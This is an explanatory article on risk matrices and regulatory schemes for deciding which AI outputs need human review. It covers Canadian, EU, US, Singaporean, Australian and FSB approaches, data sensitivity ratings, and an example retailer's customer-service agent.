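# Risk matrices for AI decisions: data sensitivity, business impact, model confidence and downstream action

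## What is a risk matrix for AI decisions?

A risk matrix is a table or scoring rule that turns ratings on two or more factors into a risk level. The military, airlines, drug makers and many other industries use such tables to decide which hazards to address first. In the most common form, one axis shows the likelihood of a harmful event, the other shows its severity, and each cell holds a level such as low, medium or high. The assessor picks a row and a column, usually using written descriptions, and reads off the level where they meet.

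Organisations that let AI systems make decisions, or help people make them, use the risk matrix for the narrower purpose of deciding which AI outputs can take effect at once and which need a person to check them first. An organisation that handles thousands of outputs needs a rule to separate the two.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* contains an ordinary risk matrix. The agency, which supports digital projects across the Australian government, wrote the document for departments considering an AI project. It predates the agency's current assessment tool, issued in December 2025.

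| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Major | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High | High | High |

The boundaries between levels are a matter of judgement. In this table, a rare event with severe consequences counts as medium, and so does an almost certain event with insignificant ones. The ratings also depend heavily on how their terms are defined. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to its current guidance defines "insignificant" harm to the accessibility of a public service as a brief inconvenience that staff resolve quickly, and "minor" harm as real but reversible difficulties for some people.

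An AI project usually carries several risks, so the assessor applies the matrix more than once. The current Australian tool has eight categories of risk, each with its own rating. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment*, the highest of the eight ratings becomes the rating for the whole project, and an assessor who is unsure between two ratings must choose the higher one.

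### From two axes to four factors

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) stayed close to the ordinary matrix in its 2020 AI governance framework. The matrix's axes are the probability and severity of harm to an individual or organisation, but the result guides how far a person should take part in the decision. In the PDPC's example, an online shop recommends food products to its customers. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can let the system run without human intervention. The PDPC also considers the nature of the harm, whether it can be reversed, and whether a person can feasibly take part.

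A fuller matrix for AI decisions gives some of these considerations a place of their own. It combines four factors:

- Data sensitivity is how much harm would follow if someone exposed or misused the data that the system reads or produces.
- Business impact is the loss to the organisation if the output is wrong, as distinct from the harm to the people affected.
- Model confidence is a number, the confidence score, that a model or the software around it attaches to an output as an estimate that the output is correct.
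- Downstream action is what happens in the world because of the output, from informing a reader to executing a payment.

Data sensitivity, business impact and downstream action mostly relate to how severe a mistake would be. Only the confidence score directly indicates how likely a particular output is to be wrong, and it is reliable only if the organisation has compared past scores with actual outcomes. The scheme also needs a rating for harm to customers or citizens, since a mistake that barely affects the company can seriously harm a customer.

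The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a more recent list of factors. It covers AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out steps with tools, such as sending a message or changing a record. The framework groups the factors under the two traditional headings, impact and likelihood. The impact factors are the tolerance for error in the field where the agent is used, the agent's access to sensitive data and external systems, and the scope and reversibility of its actions. The likelihood factors are the agent's freedom to define its own workflow, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to outside systems, and dependence on an agent that another company supplies or operates.

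Neither list includes model confidence. IMDA mentions it later, as something to show a person who must approve an action. The omission is reasonable because the lists are for an assessment done before deployment, when there are no live outputs to score.

### Risk tiers and routing rules

A risk matrix for AI decisions has two uses. Before deployment, it assigns a risk tier to an entire AI use case, which determines the controls required. In operation, it provides a rule for sending each output to either automatic execution or human review.

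Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 cases a month. The agent can answer questions about deliveries, draft replies for employees to send, pay refunds, cancel orders, and change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. The retailer's risk committee assigns the agent a tier when it decides, before launch, that the agent needs security testing, activity logs and a named owner. Later, when the agent has prepared a refund, software applies a routing rule to determine whether the money is sent immediately or held for an employee.

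Some companies already sort AI projects to decide how much review each one needs. According to an account published by the PDPC, Mastercard gives each proposed AI activity an initial risk score based on factors including the types and sources of data and the impact of the decisions on individuals. High-risk proposals go to a governance council, and low-risk ones proceed straight to model development. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD distinguishes five levels of agency in its AI agents. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, those in the middle undergo an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels undergo a technical architecture review, with testing where appropriate.

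Before the software company Dayos launched an agent to handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily the action could be reversed and how feasible human review was at each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos calls these groups tiers, but they work as a rule, written in advance, for routing each type of request.

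The agent records a confidence score for its actions in the first group, and a reviewer sees it in periodic audits, but the score was not one of the three criteria that determined the groups. The scheme still depends on how the agent interprets each request. If the agent mistook a permissions change for a routine access request, the restrictions Dayos intended for that change would not apply. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year on software licences, but it gives no error rate. The case therefore shows how a company can build such a rule, but not how well it works.

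An organisation can write most of a routing rule in advance because it already knows most of the inputs. The retailer knows which customer records its agent can read, which tools the agent can call, and roughly what a mistaken refund costs. It cannot know the confidence score beforehand because the score changes with every output.

The other inputs can also vary. A customer may mention an illness while asking about a parcel, and a refund may be for $15 or $1,500. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has a routing rule that allows for such changes. A developer can approve in advance a type of command that fetches documentation, but if a later command looks similar and also writes an unexpected file, the system can require fresh approval.

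### Levels of human involvement

"Human review" can take different forms. In the strictest, a person approves each output before it takes effect. The PDPC calls this "human-in-the-loop" and gives the example of a doctor who consults an AI system about an unfamiliar condition but makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. In a looser form, "human-over-the-loop", a person monitors the system and can take control when something goes wrong. The PDPC compares this to a driver who follows a navigation system but changes the route when the road ahead is congested.

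People may also review outputs only afterwards, usually by sampling them. The PDPC calls a system "human-out-of-the-loop" if it executes decisions without human oversight or any option to override them, though such a system can still be audited. Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, chose this approach for matching drivers with passengers, which involves more than 5,000 allocations a minute. Even if a reviewer needed only ten seconds for each allocation, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at any moment, and a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone. The company reviews the model's performance instead.

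IMDA uses a four-level scale for how much human approval an agent needs. At the strictest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval at every significant step, such as writing to a database. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the least strict level, the agent completes its task without approval, though someone may audit it later. The same agent can be at different levels for different actions.

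The timing of a check determines what it can achieve. Approval can stop a wrong action if the reviewer notices the error. Monitoring can stop it only if the reviewer has time to intervene, which is doubtful when an agent completes a task in seconds. An audit comes too late to stop the action, but it can lead to a correction and reveal a fault that would otherwise recur. Dayos relies on audits every two weeks for its first group of requests, reasoning that every action in that group is reversible, but the same schedule would be a poor safeguard for payments to strangers.

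### Inherent and residual risk

A rating also depends on whether the assessor counts the safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before the organisation applies controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) defines inherent risk as the risk with the organisation's existing baseline controls in place, but without any new or additional ones. Assessors therefore don't have to estimate the risk as if basic protections such as passwords were missing.

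Whether assessors rate inherent risk or the risk left after mitigations affects the result. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, part of an earlier pilot, had assessors rate each risk after accounting for mitigations, including planned ones. The agency's current tool starts from inherent risk. The current order seems sounder for deciding which controls a use needs. If the retailer rates bank account changes as medium risk because an employee approves each one, and its policy lets medium-risk actions run automatically, the policy would remove the check that justified the rating.

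Residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, is the right measure for the later decision of whether to go ahead at all. IMDA advises organisations to judge whether this risk is tolerable, and notes that some risk always remains. Residual risk can also determine who must review a project. The Western Australian Government refers an AI project to an advisory board if any risk after mitigation is mid-range or higher, or if the project meets certain funding or cost criteria. The weakness of a residual-risk threshold is that the project team assesses its own risk. A team that overrates its own controls may place a project below the threshold for outside review.

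### Why the retailer needs more than one rule

The simplest routing rule for the retailer would be to send an output to a person whenever its confidence score falls below a single review threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an employee would review an answer about a delivery date that scored 0.85, but a change of bank account that scored 0.97 would go through without review, even though it is the more dangerous of the two. Having employees review everything would avoid this problem, but 10,000 cases a month would take 500 hours if each took three minutes.

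A wrong answer about a delivery usually just annoys the customer and requires the retailer to send a second message, although the agent must not disclose another person's address. Automatic replies with a regular audit may be enough for these questions. A draft reply does not affect the customer until an employee sends it, so the task already includes an approval step. The draft can still contain private information or a promise that the retailer does not want to keep, so this step helps only if the employee reads the draft carefully.

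A refund is a payment, and IMDA includes payments among the irreversible actions that should prompt human approval. The retailer may still reasonably treat a refund of a few dollars differently from a large one, because it can absorb an occasional small loss. The risk of a cancellation depends more on timing. An employee can perhaps restore an order a minute later, but not once the warehouse has sold the last item to someone else. A sensible rule for cancellations would therefore depend on stock as well as the value of the order.

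Changing the bank account moves no money immediately, but every later refund goes to the new account, and the customer may not notice for weeks. It is also the action a fraudster would most like to trigger. The agent may be right to have high confidence that it understands the request, even if the person making it is an impostor. The retailer therefore needs evidence of identity from outside the conversation, such as a call to the telephone number already on file, and an employee's approval regardless of the confidence score.

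## How do governments and regulators classify AI uses by risk?

A retailer can choose its own risk tiers for refunds and delivery questions, but government departments, banks and employers often have less freedom. A government or regulator has already decided which of their AI uses count as risky, or at least how they must assess the risk.

Governments and regulators commonly classify AI uses by risk in three ways. Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire, and the points add up to an impact level. The European Union lists high-risk uses in law. Singapore's financial regulator names the factors to consider and leaves each bank or insurer to rate its own uses. All three methods assign a tier to a whole AI use and provide much less guidance on single outputs. They differ in how far human involvement can lower the tier or exempt a use from the scheme.

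### A questionnaire score: Canada

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. It covers any system, tool or statistical model that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client (a person or business that the department serves). The directive also applies to partial automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

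The current questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions fall into six areas:

- Project questions cover the reasons for automation, the groups that the project serves, the chance that someone will exploit the system, and the need for new legal authority.
- System questions cover what the system can do, who developed it and who answers for it.
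- Algorithm questions cover whether the system can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning in use, and how it treats protected characteristics.
- The single decision question covers the kind of administrative decision involved.
- Impact questions cover the effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, how long a decision lasts and whether the department can reverse it.
- Data questions cover personal information, security classification and the steps taken against bias.

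The maximum scores for the six areas add up to 169. The last column below shows scores for an invented system that recommends whether applicants should receive a housing grant.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Housing grant system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
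| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The department divides the total by the maximum. Here 90 out of 169 is 53%, which puts the system in Level III. Appendix C of the directive sets out the department's duties at each level. The most important duty for a routing rule concerns who makes the decision.

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score | Who may make the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | The system, without direct human involvement |
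| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system, without direct human involvement |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision |

Other duties start at different levels. Peer review, for instance, starts at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

The housing grant system would need a person to make each final decision, unless the department earns a deduction from its risk score. The 41 mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. If the project scores at least 62 points (80%), the department takes 15% off the risk score.

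With 62 mitigation points, the housing grant system's score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. This moves the system down to Level II, where it may approve or refuse grants without direct human involvement. With 61 points, it would get no deduction and would stay at Level III. The same one-point difference separates Level II from Level III for any system with a risk score between 87 and 99.

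A single point can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision, and that point may come from a measure that has little effect on accuracy. Better data could reduce wrong refusals. An audit trail and an appeal process help an applicant after a wrong refusal, and privacy safeguards protect the applicant's information, but none of these makes the decision itself more accurate. The department might do better to keep the human decision until it has tested how often the system is wrong.

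The 15% deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and a system with the maximum risk score would still have 85% and stay at Level IV. After the assessment sets the level, carrying out the measures that the directive requires doesn't lower it. Only a new assessment with updated information can do that, so a department can't treat a Level III project as Level II because it has applied the Level III controls.

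Another problem with adding up points is that low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in one. The impact area accounts for 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst answer to every impact question and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II. Such a system is unlikely in practice, because one that could seriously harm people would probably also get points for its data and design. Still, the scoring weights the data slightly more than the consequences of the decision. Australia's method uses the highest single rating, which prevents this offsetting.

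The two governments also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. An Australian assessor who hesitates between two ratings must choose the higher, while a Canadian department that doesn't know the answer to a question selects the option with the lowest score. The Canadian approach can therefore make a system look safer than it is early in a project, when the team knows least. Canada partly corrects for this by requiring a second assessment shortly before production, when the team should know more of the answers.

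Departments must publish the final results, so outsiders can see the answers that determined a system's level. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that can categorise and triage large sets of data records a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the risk score, but the system was still at Level I. It needed no peer review and could make decisions without direct human involvement. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, so the score isn't directly comparable with current ones.

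### A legal list: the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few AI practices outright and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A company determines whether its system is high-risk by comparing the system's intended purpose with the text of the law rather than by adding up points.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first concerns products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and if the law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

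The second way is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The annex doesn't cover every AI use within the areas it lists. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

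Legislators have already assessed the risk of the uses listed in Annex III, so a company that applies Article 6 never has to rate the risk factors itself. Article 7, which allows the European Commission to add uses to the list, shows what kind of assessment this was. The Commission must consider, among other things, the nature and amount of the data, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how severe the harm could be, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. These criteria overlap heavily with the factors in a risk matrix for AI decisions.

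This makes classification more predictable than a score. Two companies that sell software for ranking job applicants should reach the same answer, and neither can lower its class by giving favorable answers on a questionnaire. However, a list doesn't account for much detail, so a small firm that ranks ten applicants a year is in the same class as a recruitment site that ranks millions.

The retailer's customer-service agent answers delivery questions, pays refunds and cancels orders, and none of these tasks appears in Annex III. Changing the bank account that receives a customer's refunds isn't listed either, although it is the most dangerous thing the agent can do. The agent would probably become high-risk if the retailer let it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The legal class is only a minimum, so the retailer still needs its own rule for account changes.

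#### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems in the listed areas do very little. Software that sorts incoming job applications into folders by date is part of recruitment, but it hardly affects who gets the job. Article 6(3) therefore takes a system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption is available when at least one of four conditions holds:

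- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured text into structured data.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A tool that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern could qualify.
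- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating the documents that an official will read.

A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets a condition for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health or behaviour. For example, a program that uses employment dates from applications to predict which applicants will be reliable could not qualify for the exemption, even if a manager made every hiring decision, but a program that only copies those dates into a table could.

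The exclusion of profiling closes a large gap. Without it, almost any supplier could describe a ranking of applicants as preparation for a human decision, even though a busy manager may never look past the top five names. Other cases are harder to judge. For example, a summary of an application can influence a manager by what it leaves out, and whether that influence is "material" depends on how managers use the summary. The supplier makes this judgement first and must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. Authorities can ask to see those reasons.

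The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to most Annex III systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

#### The American test

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies. It defined AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also listed purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as some uses in health care and law enforcement.

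The "principal basis" test excludes some of the same tools as Article 6(3) does in Europe, since a tool that merely formats a file is not the principal basis for any decision. To apply the test, an agency has to look at how a decision is actually made. If an official signs every benefit refusal but always follows the system's recommendation, the output can still be the principal basis for the refusal. It may not be if the official gathers other evidence and regularly departs from the recommendation, but the agency would need records of past decisions to show this.

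### A firm's own assessment: Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, gives firms more discretion. It issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after consulting on a draft the year before. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They are supervisory expectations and don't have the force of a statute, but the law firm Hogan Lovells, in its analysis of the draft, *From principles to practice*, judged it increasingly likely that MAS would examine AI governance in routine inspections.

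In its draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asked each firm to list its AI uses and assess the risk of each one. The announcement of the consultation, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), named three dimensions for this assessment: impact, complexity and reliance. As Hogan Lovells explained them, impact is the potential consequence of a failure for the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and the data. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how much human oversight there is in the process it supports.

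Suppose a bank ran an agent like the retailer's. If the agent only drafted replies for staff to send, the bank could rate its reliance on the agent as low. If the bank later let the agent send those replies itself, reliance would rise even though the model and the data stayed the same. If the agent could also change account details, impact would rise too. The bank would have to reassess the use at each step, and a record of the three ratings would show which had changed.

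Complexity is the hardest of the three to defend as a measure of risk. A one-line rule that rejects every loan applicant below a certain income can do considerable damage, while an extremely complex large language model that suggests headlines for an internal newsletter is nearly harmless. If a firm simply added a complexity rating to the others, the newsletter tool might attract more scrutiny than the loan rule. Complexity matters more indirectly, because staff may find it harder to test a complex system and to predict or notice its failures. It is therefore a reason for more testing and closer monitoring of a use that is already important.

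The final guidelines appear to put less weight on complexity. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives two examples of factors that firms should consider under the guidelines: the potential consequences of poor performance and the extent of the system's autonomy. The first corresponds closely to impact in the draft and the second to reliance. The article doesn't mention complexity, but it presents the two factors only as examples.

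Because the reliance rating takes human oversight into account, a low rating could lead a bank to relax the oversight that justified it. According to *Singapore*, a summary by another law firm, Baker McKenzie, the draft offered a way to avoid this by distinguishing inherent from residual risk.

The final guidelines also let a firm rely on basic policies if poor AI performance is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. The draft had required the full set of controls when AI was an integrated part of a business process, and basic policies otherwise. A basic policy might restrict what confidential information staff may enter. The Straits Times lists drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials as uses for which basic policies are enough. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting call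 for closer scrutiny and stronger controls.

The newer test is better for assigning a risk tier. A bank may use AI to summarize meetings every working day without putting anyone at much risk, while occasional, informal use of AI to judge a loan application could lead to someone losing a home. The risk still depends on the details, since a summary of a meeting about a customer's complaint may contain sensitive information, and marketing material can make false claims about an investment.

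According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, firms should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, which cover governance, inventories and risk assessment, from 7 October 2027. They should meet those in Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight, by 7 October 2028. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

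Firms rate themselves, as project teams in Western Australia do, so two banks may put the same product in different tiers. Outsiders can compare Canada's assessments because they are published, but they can't compare the firms' ratings. However, a bank knows much more than a legislator about its own customers and systems. When an AI agent gains a new tool, the bank can reassess that use without waiting for anyone to amend a list.

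### From a risk tier to an approval trigger: the FSB

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters, published a report on AI on 15 October 2026, a week after the MAS guidelines. The report sets out 12 non-binding "sound practices" for financial institutions, mainly for their boards and senior managers. Four cover governance across the whole organisation, and eight cover managing an AI system throughout its lifecycle.

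The FSB's scheme, like Singapore's, relies on the firm's own assessment. Under the fifth practice in the FSB's July consultation (FSB, 2026), firms assess the materiality and risk of each AI use at inception and again afterwards. Materiality is roughly how much the use matters to the firm and the people it serves. The result affects several later choices, including which model to buy and how thoroughly to test it.

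Repeating the assessment is especially important for agents. An agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, particularly if it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final report, as described in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If a bank rated an agent when the agent could only read account records, the bank can't rely on that rating once the agent can also make payments.

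Under the tenth practice, firms match human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of the AI use. Complexity is used more sensibly here than in Singapore's draft, because it helps determine how to supervise a system instead of standing in for the harm the system could do. Explainability also helps determine how to supervise a system. If a bank can't tell why a system recommended a payment, the employee who must approve the payment needs another way to check it, such as calling the customer.

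#### Six models of oversight

The June draft described six models of human oversight. In the most hands-on model, a person approves every rule before it goes into use. This model is limited when the system is an agent. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and it becomes less practical for people to watch them in real time as firms deploy more agents.

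The draft therefore favoured a "human-in-command" model for agents, in which people decide what an agent may do and set its limits but don't approve each decision. It also expected firms to eventually need "AI-in-the-loop" monitoring, in which other AI systems alert people when performance drops or an agent's behaviour drifts.

Both ideas reduce the work of oversight, but each has weaknesses. If people only set the limits, a harmful action within them can go ahead without anyone seeing it. Monitoring by another AI system helps only if that system detects the problem, and it may miss the same things as the agent, especially if the two share a model or data source. Someone also has to respond to the alerts before the agent finishes.

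#### Triggers for human approval

The FSB's final report is stricter about agents than its draft. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB attributed the changes to comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks.

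A trigger can make human-in-command oversight more protective without bringing back approval of every step. The agent works freely until it reaches a point the bank has set in advance, where it must stop and ask for approval. For example, The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the draft called for human approval of high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds.

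Suppose a bank's agent handles 2,000 payments a day, and 60 of them exceed the limit above which staff must approve a payment. If each approval takes five minutes, staff spend five hours a day on them, compared with nearly 167 hours if they reviewed all 2,000. Someone who knows the limit can avoid review by splitting a large payment into several small ones, so the bank also needs to require approval when the total sent to one recipient passes a set amount, and probably for the first payment to a new account.

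The FSB also replaced its suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager can tell a new employee to ask about "anything unusual" and reasonably expect them to know what that means. An agent may interpret that instruction very differently, so the bank should define its triggers by amounts, recipients and types of action that software can check.

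### Where model confidence comes in

None of these schemes uses the model's confidence in an output to set a system's risk class. Canada's questionnaire doesn't include it in its six areas. Under the EU's AI Act, the class depends on the system's intended purpose, and the American test depends on the effect of the decision and the output's role in it. Confidence is also not among the factors reported for the Singapore guidelines or among the five characteristics in the FSB's practice on oversight.

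Regulators mostly consider how well a system performs after its use has been assigned a risk class. The FSB, for instance, wants firms to evaluate performance in proportion to the materiality and risk of the use. High-risk uses therefore get more testing, and good results don't move them to a lower class. This order makes sense because a credit model that is right 99% of the time is still used to decide who gets credit, and a wrong refusal harms an applicant just as much when such errors are rare.

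A confidence score fits most naturally among the FSB's triggers, since they apply while the agent is working. A bank could require approval whenever the score fell below a set value. The bank can read the FSB's own example, transaction size, directly from the payment instruction, whereas using a confidence score would mean relying partly on the agent's own output to determine when the agent needs supervision.

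## How are data sensitivity and business impact rated?

Before a bank can set the amount above which its AI agent must ask for approval, it has to decide how much harm a mistake would do. Organisations usually start with two ratings they already use. Security teams rate the sensitivity of data, and risk managers rate the impact of an error on the business. Neither group designed its rating for AI decisions, and both ratings can miss harm to the person a decision affects.

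### Data classes and FIPS 199

Many organisations sort their data into four classes, although the names vary:

- Public data is information that anyone may see, such as a shop's opening hours.
- Internal data is meant for employees but would do little harm outside, such as a script for answering complaints.
- Confidential data could harm customers or the organisation if it leaked. Names, addresses and order histories usually belong here.
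- Restricted data could do serious harm, so only a few people may use it. Passwords and bank account numbers are typical examples.

The class determines who can open a file, how the organisation stores it and which AI tools may process it. These classes mostly concern secrecy, but data can cause problems without leaking. For example, if someone changes the opening hours on the retailer's website, customers will turn up when the shop is closed.

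US federal agencies rate each type of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability under FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity is unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is a disruption of access.

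Each rating is low, moderate or high. A low rating means a limited adverse effect, such as a minor financial loss or minor harm to people. A moderate rating means a serious effect, which can include significant harm to people but not death or life-threatening injury. A high rating means a severe or catastrophic effect. Public information on an agency's web server might need no confidentiality rating but still rate moderate for integrity and availability.

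A computer system usually holds several types of information. For each kind of loss, the system gets the highest rating of any type it holds, which NIST calls the "high water mark". One of NIST's examples is a power plant whose control system holds both sensor readings and routine administrative information.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Not applicable | High | High |
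| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Low | High | High |

In the example, the plant's managers then raise the system's confidentiality rating to moderate, because disclosing how the system works could do more damage than disclosing the administrative files. The high water mark is therefore a minimum that people can raise. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system's overall level is the highest of its three ratings. Organisations can apply the same rule to the factors in a risk matrix.

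If the retailer's customer-service agent can read opening hours, order histories and bank account numbers, its confidentiality rating comes from the bank account numbers, even if most customers only ask about parcels. The retailer could lower the rating for most of the work by using two agents and giving only one of them access to bank details.

NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-60, helps agencies identify the types of information they hold and suggests impact levels for some of them, so they don't have to rate every type from scratch. A company could similarly keep one list of ratings for all its AI projects, so that two teams don't rate the same customer records differently.

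### Special categories under the GDPR

European law singles out some personal data as especially sensitive. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lists these special categories:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin
- data revealing political opinions
- data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs
- data revealing trade union membership
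- genetic data
- biometric data used to identify a person uniquely
- data about health
- data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation

Under the GDPR, an organisation may not process special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if the decision is legally binding or significantly affects them, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate report on AI. If such a decision uses special categories of data, the organisation needs explicit consent or must show that the decision is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

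The list of special categories is a poor substitute for a full sensitivity rating because it leaves out bank account numbers, income and home addresses. A thief could do more with any of these than with a customer's union membership. The retailer should raise the rating for data in the special categories, but should not assume that all other data has low sensitivity.

### How labels can mislead

People usually assign sensitivity labels to data one file or field at a time. An AI system can combine many fields and write something new, so a label that was right for a file may be too low for what the system produces from it.

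Harmless items can add up to a sensitive profile. Suppose a customer's record shows an address, a recent order for an expensive camera and a note asking the courier to hold parcels until the 14th. A burglar who saw all three would know what to steal, where it is and when nobody will be home. The high water mark method misses this because it rates the whole record by the highest label among its items, and none of the three would have a high label by itself.

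A model can also infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. Regular orders for glucose test strips suggest diabetes, and a weekly order of kosher food suggests a religion. Since Article 9 covers data "revealing" religious beliefs, the retailer can't safely treat a shopping history as ordinary data once its agent draws such conclusions. If the inference is wrong, a customer who buys test strips for her father could receive unwanted messages about diabetes, or have the error passed on to another company.

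Outputs can be more sensitive than inputs even when the model infers nothing. A customer might mention a bereavement in one message and unpaid bills in another, months apart. If the agent summarises both in a line at the top of the customer's account, every employee who opens the account will see them, and they will be much easier to find and copy.

The retailer could give each output at least the label of its most sensitive input, and a higher one if the output describes someone's health, beliefs or finances. Sometimes a lower label is reasonable. For example, a monthly count of late parcels comes from thousands of confidential orders but may be harmless to publish. An employee should approve such exceptions once for each type of report.

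### Exposure and wrong decisions

Even an accurate sensitivity rating is a poor guide to the harm from a wrong decision. If the retailer's agent cancels the wrong order, no data has leaked and the agent had permission to change the record, so the mistake isn't a security breach of the kind FIPS 199 covers.

For simplicity, NIST also leaves a system's processes out of the rating, assuming that the information alone indicates the worst case. This assumption is weak for AI agents. An agent that reads customer accounts to answer questions would get the same rating as one that reads the same accounts and also issues refunds. An organisation that relied on data sensitivity alone would protect both agents equally well against data theft, but might not notice that one of them can spend money.

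A risk matrix needs to rate the impact of an error separately from data sensitivity, because one can be high when the other is low. A tool that suggests titles for confidential medical reports handles very sensitive data, but a poor title does little damage. A tool that reads the temperature of a hospital's vaccine refrigerator handles data that hardly anyone would want to steal, but a wrong reading could lead staff to give patients spoiled vaccines.

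### Australia's consequence table

Australia's AI impact assessment tool rates impact using the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, which describes five levels of consequence for each of eight risks: reduced access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or the environment, loss of privacy, two kinds of security problem, and damage to the government's reputation.

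| Level | Loss of privacy |
|---|---|
| Insignificant | Staff quickly correct data handling errors that compromise no sensitive information |
| Minor | "Isolated exposure of limited sensitive data" affects a small group |
| Moderate | A breach involves moderate amounts of sensitive data and causes some people inconvenience and distress |
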